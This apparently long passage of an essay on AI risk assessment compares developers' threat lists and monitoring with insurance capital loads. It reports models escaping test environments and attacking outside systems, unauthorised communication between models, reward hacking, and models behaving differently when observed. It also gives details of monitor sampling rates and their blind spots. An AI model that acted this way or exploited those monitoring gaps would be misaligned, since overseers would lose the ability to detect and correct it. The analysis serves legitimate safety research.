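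Even a rare behaviour will eventually appear if a model is run enough times. Anthropic found its three incidents in a review of 141,006 runs, or about one in every 47,000. A developer that checked a random 5% of those runs would have had about an 86% chance of missing all three. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had run.

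### Whether monitoring worked

Developers can cite cases where monitoring worked as intended. OpenAI describes a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While a limited group was using the model internally, the company observed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. Because OpenAI was monitoring this use, it could pause access, write new tests, strengthen the safeguards and then restore access.

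Anthropic also has some experimental evidence that its precautions helped. In April 2026 it stopped changing its training environments, the tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as rewarding models that cheat. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, this model broke out of its isolated environment and attacked outside systems. Several of the company's public models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations.

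The experiment suggests that worse incidents could have happened without this work. But Claude models had already gained access to real systems by then, so good behaviour in a simulation is only somewhat reassuring.

Critics reply that developers found many of the problems late or by accident. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that the earliest of its three incidents went undetected for about three months. Casar saw nothing in the company's answers to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught them. Casar also noted that a team at OpenAI saw unauthorised communication by the models in late May, but that the company did not escalate it. eWEEK's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not catch the Hugging Face intrusion when it happened.

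The companies concede part of this. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier security effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

Some failures also affected the evidence that developers use to judge their models. Anthropic checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It tries to keep that reasoning away from the systems that grade the models, since grading it could teach a model to leave those signs out. Anthropic found that the reasoning had reached the grading systems in 5.1% of the training episodes for Mythos Preview, although it had previously believed that it had removed almost all such leaks. Filters meant to keep examples of deceptive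 AI behaviour out of the training data had also been misconfigured for several generations of models, which Anthropic noticed only while investigating something else.

Both readings are partly right, because they concern different stages. Developers usually responded quickly once they understood that something was wrong, but reaching that point could take months. That delay matters more for a bound on total risk, because a fast response adds little to the time a gap stays open. If a developer creates two serious gaps a year and takes eleven months to find each one, an average of 2 × 11/12 ≈ 1.8 gaps are open at any moment. If it takes one month to find each gap, the average is about 0.17.

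OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes making investigations of misalignment incidents part of the case for continuing to train a model. It would help if developers also recorded how long each problem had lasted and how they found it. Outsiders could then make at least a rough estimate of how many problems remain undiscovered.

### Harms outside the lists

A company can look for threats that are missing from its list. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDBO (2026), the company found attempts at dangerous biological research, as well as misuse by spyware vendors and state-sponsored propaganda groups. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for spyware or propaganda, but the company was looking for both.

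Harm to individual users is also outside the lists. Families have sued chatbot and AI companion companies over the deaths of teenagers who used their products, but these cases fall below the severity thresholds in safety frameworks and California's law.

The omission of these harms from the lists looks mainly like a scope decision, since developers know about them and handle them elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a community safety report, dated 30 October 2026, with new protections for teenagers.

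An insurer has to pay for kitchen fires, so it estimates them from past claims and includes them in its total. A developer can leave user harms out of a finding that catastrophic risk is low, but it must include them if it concludes, as Anthropic did in February, that its activities as a whole pass a societal cost-benefit test.

Many small harms, such as a thousand small frauds, can also add up to a large total without any single incident meeting the severity threshold. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and contributes to one death a year for every 5 million of them. That would be 100 deaths a year, but no single incident would approach California's threshold of more than 50 people. These numbers are invented, and it would often be hard to tell how much a chatbot had contributed to a death.

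Companies have some freedom in where they draw this line. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Developers might also have to assess some user harms under the European Code of Practice, because its wider search for risks includes risks to public health.

Harms to users would suggest a gap in the lists if the same cause could do much more damage elsewhere. A model that encourages one person's delusions is usually a product-safety problem. If millions of people relied on that model for political or medical advice, the same tendency might amount to harmful manipulation, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind list but Anthropic and Meta do not. Developers should be able to learn something about this from the cases they already have, because harms to users, unlike biological attacks, are common enough to count.

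## Arguments that unlisted threats add little risk

Developers can count cases of harm to users, but they can't do this for catastrophes that would happen in ways nobody has described. To claim that total risk is low, they have to argue that these unlisted threats add little to it. The fullest published argument of this kind, in the second section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, covers only harm from misaligned models.

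### Anthropic's eight pathways

The section mainly covers two models, Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one called Model 2. Axios reported that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that these models' misaligned computations would cause despite safeguards. Roughly, a computation is misaligned if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles, though honest mistakes don't count.

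Anthropic divides this risk into three parts. In symbols,

R = C + N + E

- C is harm through eight pathways that Anthropic describes, from misalignment that nobody intended.
- N is harm through any other pathway, also from misalignment that nobody intended.
- E is harm from misalignment that a person or an AI system engineered on purpose.

The eight pathways are holding back effort on safety research, actively undermining that research, hiding flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models, escaping, running in secret inside the company, undermining research at other AI developers, and undermining decisions in major governments.

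Most of the argument is about C. Anthropic splits it by kind of misalignment and breaks each kind into three factors:

C = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

Here p is the chance that this kind of misalignment exists, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

| Kind of misalignment | p | h | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
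| 2. Unknown, severe and pervasive, so that it affects many kinds of input | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| 3. Unknown, severe and limited to certain contexts | Low for p and h together (Claim 4) | See p | Low (Claim 5) |

Anthropic supports Claim 3 partly by noting that it trained earlier models in similar ways and never found them to be pervasively misaligned. It has also deliberately trained models to misbehave, and their misbehaviour was easy to spot. For Claim 5, it argues that a model would usually need several attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one.

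Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they are doing. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

In an invented example that measures harm as a fraction of one catastrophe, the three kinds of misalignment contribute 1 × 1% × 5%, 0.5% × 20% × 50% and 5% × 5% × 20%. Each product is 0.05%, so C is 0.15%. If the eight pathways carry 90% of the unintended risk, N is about 0.017%. If they carry 30%, N is 0.35%, more than twice C. None of the nine factors in the formula helps estimate that share.

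Anthropic addresses N in Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", which gets about two pages, compared with nine for Claim 1. Anthropic argues that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, came up with the eight pathways, and has a good case for each that the harm is unlikely or that safeguards would stop it. Claim 7 also supports part of the estimate of C. According to thezvi, Anthropic refers back to Claim 7 when narrowing irreversible harm inside the company to two pathways, escape and secret operation.

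For E, Claim 8 is that inserting a capable hidden flaw without detection would be difficult, and that few people able to do it would want a catastrophe. thezvi objects that someone might insert a flaw for a modest purpose and accidentally cause something much worse. The objection seems right, and the argument about motives does not address it.

Anthropic thinks its arguments probably still support a rating of "very low", but rates the risk "low" because it has become less certain. Even if every claim is correct, the rating covers only one category of threat. It doesn't cover a person who uses a model to attack a power grid, or an agent that does great damage through an honest mistake.

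### Whether the eight pathways are a fair sample

Developers test a machine learning model on examples they kept out of its training, because a good score on the training examples may show only that the model memorised them. thezvi applies the same idea to Claim 7. Anthropic designed its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind, so its success against those eight is little evidence of how it would handle a ninth. Success would be better evidence if the pathways were a "held out test set", meaning ones that nobody had prepared for.

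Even a fair test with eight pathways would leave much uncertainty. Suppose an outside team wrote eight new pathways in secret and Anthropic's existing safeguards stopped them all. If the safeguards fail against a share f of all pathways, the chance that they stop all eight is (1 − f)⁸, which stays above 5% until f reaches about 31%. A perfect score would therefore still be compatible with safeguards that fail against three pathways in ten.

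Real incidents come closest to such a test. In most of those that developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026, the developer had not clearly described the route beforehand, and the relevant safeguards were often missing or switched off. The sample is biased towards failure, since an attempt that a safeguard blocked may never become an incident. But the results don't suggest that preparing for listed routes reliably protects against unlisted ones.

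A careful search that finds nothing is some evidence that little remains to be found, and the evidence is stronger if the search was likely to find what was there. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an important ninth pathway exists. If a search would find it 90% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. If the search would find it only 60% of the time, the chance falls to about 29%. Anthropic has not estimated how likely its own search was to find such a pathway, and an estimate would be hard to defend without a record of past searches and what they missed.

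Anthropic's definition of "severe" misalignment is also a problem, because it covers misalignment that could contribute to one of the company's priority pathways. A finding that severe misalignment is unlikely does not, strictly, apply to misalignment that would cause a catastrophe some other way. thezvi worries that definitions like this encourage people to treat the chosen examples as the threats that matter. In practice, much of the evidence would still apply, because a model that shows no sign of hidden goals is probably also less likely to cause harm through an unlisted pathway.

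Anthropic has been more careful about this elsewhere. It published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Three days later it clarified that certain passages concerned only risks from failures similar to those it had already identified in that model, "not all future alignment risks". A similar sentence would make Claim 7 much easier to accept, but the claim would then no longer bound N.

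### Safeguards and capabilities that many routes share

The best reply to these objections is that some safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft, can work against routes to harm that their designers never thought of. Similarly, a developer that can shut down a misbehaving agent within minutes can do so regardless of what the agent was doing.

The remaining risk depends heavily on how far safeguards generalise to unlisted pathways. Suppose that without safeguards 90% of the risk would come through listed pathways and 10% through unlisted ones, and that safeguards prevent 95% of the listed harm. The table shows how much of an original 100 units of risk would remain.

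| Share of unlisted harm that safeguards prevent | Listed risk left | Unlisted risk left | Unlisted share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 50% | 4.5 | 5 | 53% |
| 0% | 4.5 | 10 | 69% |

Even if a threat list covers nearly all the risk that exists before safeguards are applied, unlisted threats can make up most of the risk that remains afterward. As a developer gets better at stopping the listed threats, the total risk depends more on whether its safeguards also work against unlisted ones.

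Monitoring can reduce the risk from unlisted threats, but only to a limited extent. According to thezvi, one of Anthropic's monitors reads a 25% sample of the potentially impactful steps taken by its most common coding agents. If the sample is random and a model took ten harmful steps there, the monitor would have a 94% chance of reading at least one of them, whatever their purpose. Anthropic samples some other internal traffic at only 0.2%, which would reduce that chance to 2%. The monitor also has to recognise the step as harmful. In two of Anthropic's tests, a second stage that filters out false alarms discarded most of the true alarms.

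Another reply is that many routes to catastrophe need the same capabilities. Meta made a similar argument when it listed failures of control instead of disasters. Anthropic's Claim 1 can do the same work, although Anthropic mostly uses it to support the claims about the eight pathways. If a catastrophe requires a model to hide its plans for weeks, and the model can't do that, then every route of this kind is closed, including those nobody has described. For unlisted pathways,

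P(catastrophe) ≤ P(model can hide its plans) + P(catastrophe that needs no hiding)

This argument supports a small N much better than a hard search does, because it replaces an open-ended list with one capability that people can test. thezvi, who doubts Claim 7, thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now. Anthropic has also asked its models to guess the main weaknesses in its monitoring, and neither Mythos 5 nor Model 2 named the ones that worry Anthropic most. A model might have withheld those weaknesses in order to exploit them, so this is only mildly reassuring.

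The last term of the inequality remains. The models that broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, for example, didn't need any long-hidden plan.

thezvi also expects that a model's behaviour could change suddenly. A capable model may see that some harmful strategy is too risky to try, and then begin to use it once it can succeed. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its own argument. Testing for a shared capability is therefore useful only if the developer repeats the tests often enough to catch such a change.

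### What outside reviewers found

An outside reader may notice a route to harm that the writers of a risk assessment missed. METR noticed one in Anthropic's February 2026 report, which rated the risk from automated research very low because Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to fully automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that progress could speed up enormously without full automation, if AI ran all the experiments, engineering and analysis while people still chose the direction of research.

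METR also found the evidence thin. Anthropic's earlier tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five people first gave higher answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

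In the February chapter, Anthropic assessed only AI research because it expected this field to give early warning of dangerous automation in others. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. It was "uncertain" whether Anthropic's finding about AI research was enough to call the whole risk low.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. A missing route can therefore undermine an argument without making its conclusion wrong. But a reader who had only Anthropic's report would have had no good reason to believe that the risk was very low.

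The same route came up again in August, when Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress. Its policy treats such a doubling as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive non-public data for the review.

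Reviewers often have less information to work with. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the section that contains Claim 7. The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only a report can find a gap in its reasoning, as METR did with the February report, but they have little chance of finding a part of the company that the report never mentions, such as the contractor platforms that ran without biology classifiers.

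### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more general criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote it as part of a series for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, but the views are their own. They reviewed five developers' frameworks, the latest from March 2025, and found that the developers repeatedly identify individual risks where they should estimate total risk.

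Collman and colleagues' best example is from Anthropic's policy of March 2025. The policy called for a compelling case that none of the threat models Anthropic left unevaluated carried substantial risk, which is almost exactly the premise a bound needs. But the same policy left out highly persuasive models because Anthropic did not yet understand that capability well enough. Collman and colleagues would accept leaving out such persuasion if a well-supported finding put its risk below some percentage. They don't accept lack of understanding as a reason, and they are right, because a poorly understood threat could be large or small.

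They compare a framework to a plan for crossing a minefield, which should avoid the mines people can detect, improve the detector, and allow for the mines it still can't find. They think most frameworks attempt the first, some have started on the second, and the third is largely absent. They contrast this with industries that assume they have missed something. Oil companies, for example, distinguish known risks, which managers have formally accepted or planned for, from unknown ones, and investigate accidents and near misses to turn unknown risks into known ones.

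They also warn that covering 99% of the ways into a system might stop only 1% of attacks if attackers look for the gap. Whether this applies to AI threats depends on who or what chooses the route. Covering 99% of routes might prevent most accidents, since accidents don't result from a search for unguarded routes. But a skilled attacker does search for them, and a misaligned model that understood its monitors might too. This is another reason Claim 1 matters so much to Anthropic's case.

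Collman and colleagues want developers to publish risk estimates for every source of risk, including unknown ones, and predict that honest estimates would show the risk to be unacceptable. That prediction depends on their broader view that superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely lead to disaster, but their case for publishing the estimates does not. A developer that disagreed with them about the danger would have even more reason to publish, provided there was a sensible way to estimate the risk from threats that aren't listed.

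### Estimating the remainder from what people have found

Statisticians have methods for estimating how much a search has missed. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed one during their wartime work on codes, and ecologists now use it to judge how many species they haven't seen. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is

number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

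Suppose a developer has recorded 40 incidents, and 6 types of incident appear only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 6 ÷ 40 = 15%. The calculation counts the incidents whose type doesn't appear among the other 39. Each of those 6 would have been new to a developer who had recorded only the others.

The 15% is a share of incidents, though, and doesn't measure harm. If a familiar incident costs $1 million on average and a new type costs $100 million, the new types account for about 95% of the expected cost. A log of mostly small failures is weak evidence about catastrophes, which may not resemble anything in it.

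The result also depends on how finely the developer sorts its incidents. If each of the ten cases from 2025 and 2026 counts as one incident, they fit into four broad groups: dangerous or unauthorised use of models (three cases), agents that did more than they should have (five), spyware and propaganda (one), and harm to users (one). Two of the ten cases are alone in their group, so the estimate is 20%. If each case counts as its own type because its details differ, the estimate is 100%. The finer sorting is probably more relevant for bounding risk, because developers mostly listed the right broad categories but missed the specific routes to harm.

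Capture-recapture compares two searches. Biologists use it to count fish by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it probably finds about half of all hazards, and its 15 suggest a total of 30:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the lists contain 25 different hazards, so about 5 are missing from both.

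This works only if the teams searched independently, but developers and regulators have borrowed from one another. Suppose the second team copied 5 of its 15 hazards from the first. It then found only 10 itself, 5 of which are also on the first list. The estimate becomes 20 × 10 ÷ 5 = 40, with 15 hazards missing instead of 5. The formula can give absurd results when applied to real lists. The European Code of Practice names four risks, and OpenAI's framework for complying with it names the same four, so the formula gives 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4, which implies that no risks are missing.

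Some hazards are also easier to think of than others. Two teams that never spoke would both list biological weapons and might both miss an obscure hazard. The overlap between their lists would then make the searches look more thorough than they were.

A developer could still use the method by having its teams work separately. Anthropic already has something close to this. A METR staff member tried to defeat its internal monitoring and, according to thezvi, found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. The absence of worse ones is encouraging, but it would be useful to know how many of the known weaknesses the tester also found independently, because a small overlap would suggest that many remain undiscovered.

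The rule of three gives an upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe when none has occurred. If an event has the same chance p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 300 trials without a catastrophe would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the chance per trial.

AI developers have few trials of the right kind. For three years without a catastrophe, the exact formula gives a ceiling of 63% a year, which is too high to be useful. Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help. A billion conversations without a catastrophe give a ceiling of 3 in a billion per conversation, which still allows an average of up to three catastrophes in the next billion. However finely a developer divides its history, it needs a catastrophe-free record about 300 times as long as the period ahead to get the ceiling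 on that period's risk below 1%.

The rule also requires the trials to be alike, but each new model may have new abilities, and people give it more access and more work than earlier models. The rule is more useful for narrow questions about one model in one setting, such as how often it tries to leave a test environment over thousands of similar runs.

Developers' revisions to their lists give a rougher indication of how much a first list omits. Meta's second framework lists three threats, one of which, loss of control, was missing from the first. By Meta's later judgement, its first list had therefore omitted a third of the categories that belonged on it. This is a share of categories, not of risk, and one company's revision is a tiny sample, but it gives some reason to doubt that a first list omits almost nothing.

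### Structured searches for hazards

Engineers have methods that leave less to imagination than a brainstorming session. System-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, starts from the losses to avoid and a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system. For each control action, the analysts ask how it could cause harm:

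- Nobody takes the action when it is needed.
- Someone takes it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

They then look for the causes of each dangerous case, including cases where every component works as its designers intended.

This approach suits AI developers because many of their recent incidents were failures of control. An analyst using it would have found two of them without having to imagine a new kind of catastrophe. For the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests, the first question is where a request could reach a model without a classifier running. Checking every platform at Anthropic would have led to the ones its contractors used, where a setting had turned the classifiers off. The same question about network controls would have led to the test environment that had internet access by mistake.

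But the method's questions cover only what is in the diagram. An analyst working from Anthropic's own description of the company in February might have left out the contractor platforms. A diagram with 50 control actions produces 200 questions, and a team can be sure it has answered them all without being as sure that the diagram includes every control action.

Probabilistic risk assessment adapted to AI has the same limit. The systematic search that Wisakanto and colleagues propose should produce a longer and less arbitrary list than developers get by each choosing a few threats, but the final report card still combines only the risks the assessors thought to assess.

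AI models can do part of the search for unlisted threats. Anthropic had a version of Claude Mythos examine its training environments, using a broad questionnaire about whether each one rewards seeking power or resources. No human team could read so many environments as closely. thezvi calls this a good check but notes that it depends on each environment working as it appears to. If a bug makes a task impossible to complete honestly, the model in training may learn to get around the rules, and a reviewer who judged the task by its description would miss this.

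Developers could test their diagrams by having two teams draw them separately, one from outside the company with full access to its systems. If each team included platforms or controls that the other had left out, there would probably be more that neither team had found.

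## Capital loads for risk outside the models

An insurer that suspects its searches have missed a risk can hold a capital load, which is extra capital above its model's figure to allow for what the model omits. It doesn't need to identify the risk first, because the same $10 million can pay for a flood, an earthquake or something nobody expected. The main difficulty is deciding how much to hold against a loss that nobody has described.

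### What the rules require

Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, requires enough capital to survive a year's losses with a probability of 99.5%, which means covering a 1-in-200 loss. The standard applies to all the risks an insurer can quantify, so an insurer needs capital for more than the losses in its catastrophe model. Even an insurer that calculated everything correctly could have a 0.5% chance each year of losing more than its capital, or about 10% over 20 years.

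Insurers can use their own model, if a regulator approves it, or a standard formula. The standard formula has separate charges for natural, man-made and "other" catastrophes. The last of these sounds like the category that Kaplan and Garrick added for scenarios nobody had thought of, but it actually applies to five named groups of business. In EIOPA's *Sub-module for other non-life catastrophe risk*, the European insurance regulator gives the formula as

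L = √[(c₁P₁ + c₂P₂)² + (c₃P₃)² + (c₄P₄)² + (c₅P₅)²]

Here P is the premium the insurer expects to earn from each group over the next 12 months, before paying for reinsurance. The charge is the fall in the insurer's own funds that a sudden loss of L would cause. The factors c come from an annex to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014).

| Group | Business | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transport insurance and proportional reinsurance, other than marine and aviation | 100% |
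| 2 | Non-proportional transport reinsurance, other than marine and aviation | 250% |
| 3 | Miscellaneous financial loss, except some extended warranties | 40% |
| 4 | Non-proportional casualty reinsurance, other than general liability | 250% |
| 5 | Non-proportional reinsurance of credit and surety business | 250% |

Non-proportional reinsurance typically pays only the part of a loss above an agreed amount. A year's premium can be small compared with the possible loss, which is probably why these factors are so high.

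Suppose an insurer expects €20 million of premium from group 3 and €2.4 million from group 5. The two parts are €8 million and €6 million, and the formula gives √(8² + 6²) = €10 million. This is less than the sum of the parts, €14 million, because the formula treats the groups as unrelated, which makes a terrible year in both unlikely.

An insurer that sells only property cover would face no capital charge for "other" catastrophes, even if its flood and earthquake models leave out many perils. The charge also depends on premiums, so if competition forces an insurer to halve them, the charge halves too, although the insurer could lose just as much as before.

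EIOPA combines the catastrophe charges in a similar way:

total = √[(natural + non-proportional property reinsurance)² + man-made² + other²]

If the charges are 40 for natural catastrophes, 20 for man-made ones and zero for non-proportional property reinsurance, the total is 44.7. Adding an "other" charge of 10 raises it only to 45.8. That small increase is reasonable if the 10 is about right and the catastrophes are unrelated. But if the "other" charge should have been 60, the total should have been 74.8, and an auditor looking at the 45.8 would see little sign of the error.

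Actuaries have a more direct allowance, for what they call "events not in data". Solvency II requires insurers to value future claims as an average over everything that could happen, and past claims leave out whatever hasn't happened yet. One method assumes that the record shows only the lower part of the range, perhaps the lowest 99% of outcomes. The actuary chooses a curve for the full range and multiplies the average claim by

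average of the whole curve ÷ average of its lowest 99%

For a lognormal curve, a common choice for insurance losses, the load is about 9% if the spread parameter is 1 and about 58% if it is 2. Past claims can help the actuary choose between these curves, but the load is for losses beyond those claims, where the actuary has to assume the curve continues in the same way. The method corrects the average loss, so an insurer that uses it may still have the wrong estimate of its 1-in-200 loss.

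At Lloyd's, insurers operate through syndicates, groups of members who share the risks. Lloyd's has a Model Completeness Questionnaire for syndicates, and LMA's *Replay* (2026) records a July session in which two Lloyd's specialists explained how the market uses it and how to fill it in. Insurers also face pressure from rating agencies. AM Best tests whether an insurer has enough capital at several confidence levels, including 99.6% (a 1-in-250 loss), and its analysts can adjust the insurer's modelled loss if they think it omits something material.

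An insurer that studies a neglected risk can sometimes hold less capital for it. Insurance Day's *Non modelled loss and cat modelling* explains that insurers typically allocate capital conservatively to "unquantifiable" risks, so finding a way to model one can make a firm more competitive. This gives insurers an incentive to investigate gaps in their models, but also to accept a new model that is too optimistic. AI developers generally face no equivalent penalty for leaving a threat unstudied.

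The first estimate can be simple. Chhabra, of the Hanover Insurance Group, recommends making rudimentary estimates rather than none, and spending more effort on risks that are material and that the insurer can do something about.

### Percentage loads and scenario loads

In the earlier event table, an insurer's model gave a 1-in-200 loss of $40 million because it left out one event. A 20% load would raise this to $48 million, but reaching the correct figure of $100 million would have required a 150% load. The missing event would cost $150 million, so an insurer with $48 million would be $102 million short if it happened.

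The 20% load is so far off because it is a percentage of modeled losses. If the model had included the missing event, the load would have been 20% of $100 million, or $20 million. Without the event, it was only $8 million. The load shrinks as the model omits more losses, and it would be zero if the model omitted every peril.

A percentage load works better for errors that grow with the modelled loss. If builders charge 15% more after a hurricane because everyone needs them at once, an insurer can reasonably add 15% to its modelled hurricane losses.

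Insurers can instead build a load from a scenario. Suppose an insurer covers $200 million of property on one river plain and thinks a severe flood would destroy three quarters of it. It can then estimate a possible loss of $150 million, even without a flood model or any idea how often such floods happen.

To include this flood in its 1-in-200 loss, the insurer needs an annual rate. If it guesses 0.4%, its 1-in-200 loss rises from $40 million to $100 million, but at 0.2% the figure stays at $40 million and the scenario adds nothing to its capital. Few flood records are long enough to distinguish between these two rates.

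The insurer could avoid guessing the flood's probability by holding enough capital to survive it. This seems better than guessing for a few disasters that would ruin the company. The insurer can't do this for every conceivable disaster, because it would need so much capital that few customers could afford its policies.

Scenarios are especially important for catastrophes such as wars, pandemics and cyberattacks, which have little loss history. In *Non-Natural Catastrophe Exposure Management* (2024), Lloyd's says the management of these exposures is "in its infancy". Insurers often start from an actuary's loss curve and check it against scenarios. Both the curve and the scenarios depend heavily on expert judgement. Lloyd's wants insurers to document these judgements, have a range of experts challenge them, and test how much the results change when the judgements change.

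The better syndicates combine loss curves and scenarios with limits on how much they insure in one country, industry or type of product. When data is missing, they make an assumption, write it down and justify it rather than skip the estimate. AI developers could probably learn more from this work than from earthquake modelling because, as Lloyd's points out, these risks often spread through networks or depend on human behaviour, which can change quickly.

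Whatever method an insurer uses to calculate its load, the size depends on judgement, and losses can exceed it. Many years without a large loss don't show that the load is large enough. The event missing from the table has a rate of 0.4% a year, so an insurer that held far too little capital for it would still have about a 92% chance of going 20 years without the event happening.

### How insurers cap their own losses

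Insurers get firmer protection from their contracts. A policy limit caps what an insurer will pay, and an exclusion removes a cause or type of loss from the cover. A named-perils policy covers only the causes it lists, so a cause nobody thought to list normally costs the insurer nothing. A short list of perils in the policy therefore protects the insurer, whereas a short list in its risk model endangers it by leaving out losses it may have to pay.

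These protections depend on the wording. Several British insurers argued that their business interruption policies did not cover closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the UK Supreme Court largely ruled against them in 2021.

Markets can add their own limits. Lloyd's revised its guidelines to cap "line size", the amount a syndicate can take on a single risk, at £200 million, Intelligent Insurer reported. The cap was meant partly to protect the central fund, which can pay policyholders if a Lloyd's member can't. At the same time, Lloyd's dropped a limit on each syndicate's modelled 1-in-30 loss worldwide because it now had other ways to monitor that risk. A cap on line size is less sensitive to gaps in a model because it depends on what the syndicate could owe under the contract.

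The last cap is the insurer's limited liability. If claims exceed its assets, the company fails, and its shareholders lose their investment but usually don't have to pay the remaining claims.

None of this limits the damage to society. Suppose a flood does $500 million of damage, the policies cover $150 million of it, and the insurer has $48 million. Property owners bear the $350 million above the policy limits. The insurer pays $48 million and fails, and the remaining $102 million of covered damage falls on policyholders, or on a compensation fund if there is one.

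### How insurers treat AI losses

Insurers have begun to apply the same protections to AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Under one, a business's general liability policy doesn't cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A narrower version excludes only the personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation and some copyright claims.

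The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of management and professional liability policy. It would apply to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, that pays for some losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Someone must assess the system's performance at the start, so the cover suits measurable failures much better than unforeseen catastrophes.

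Exclusions are only weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. An insurer may exclude a risk because it expects large losses, can't price the risk, or wants to sell the cover separately. Whatever the reason, businesses must bear the excluded losses or buy other cover.

Insurers have particular reason to worry about accumulation, where one cause produces claims under many policies. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for up to $1 million each, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of making a full claim because of an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and would very rarely see more than 25. But if half the businesses use the same model and a fault in it affects them all, the insurer could owe $5 billion.

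An insurer could build a scenario for this by adding up the limits on every policy whose holder depends on the same AI model. It would need to know which models its customers use, including those inside software they buy. A business may not know this, just as Volvo may not have known who supplied its suppliers.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

For AI developers too, an omitted route to harm adds to total risk, whether the harm is measured in dollars or deaths, and a margin based on the listed threats can be far too small to cover it. The comparison is much weaker for what a developer can do about the problem.

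A contract can limit what a developer owes its customers, but not the harm its AI system can do, and most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have signed one. The developer's shareholders also have limited liability, so other people's losses in a catastrophe could far exceed the company's.

Capital can't undo the worst harms either. An insurer can pay to rebuild a factory, or at least support the family after a fatal accident, but no payment could restore a civilisation that had permanently lost control of its future. A load against such a loss has to make the catastrophe less likely or limit how far it spreads.

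Developers also have few past losses to check a margin against. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic explains that the company called its assessment of Claude Opus 4 a "risk report" because in related fields a "safety case" tends to mean rigorous methods backed by decades of statistics, which AI safety does not yet have.

Short periods of use therefore carry more weight than they would in insurance. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with the company's rating, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. A few weeks without major incidents is reasonable evidence about frequent problems, but much weaker evidence about rare ones or about later models.

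An AI system may affect the evidence about its own danger, for example by behaving better when it is observed. This has no real parallel in property insurance, since an earthquake fault doesn't change because seismologists are monitoring it. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI can automate research, it may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments while also being good at deception. Anthropic recommends that developers then consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

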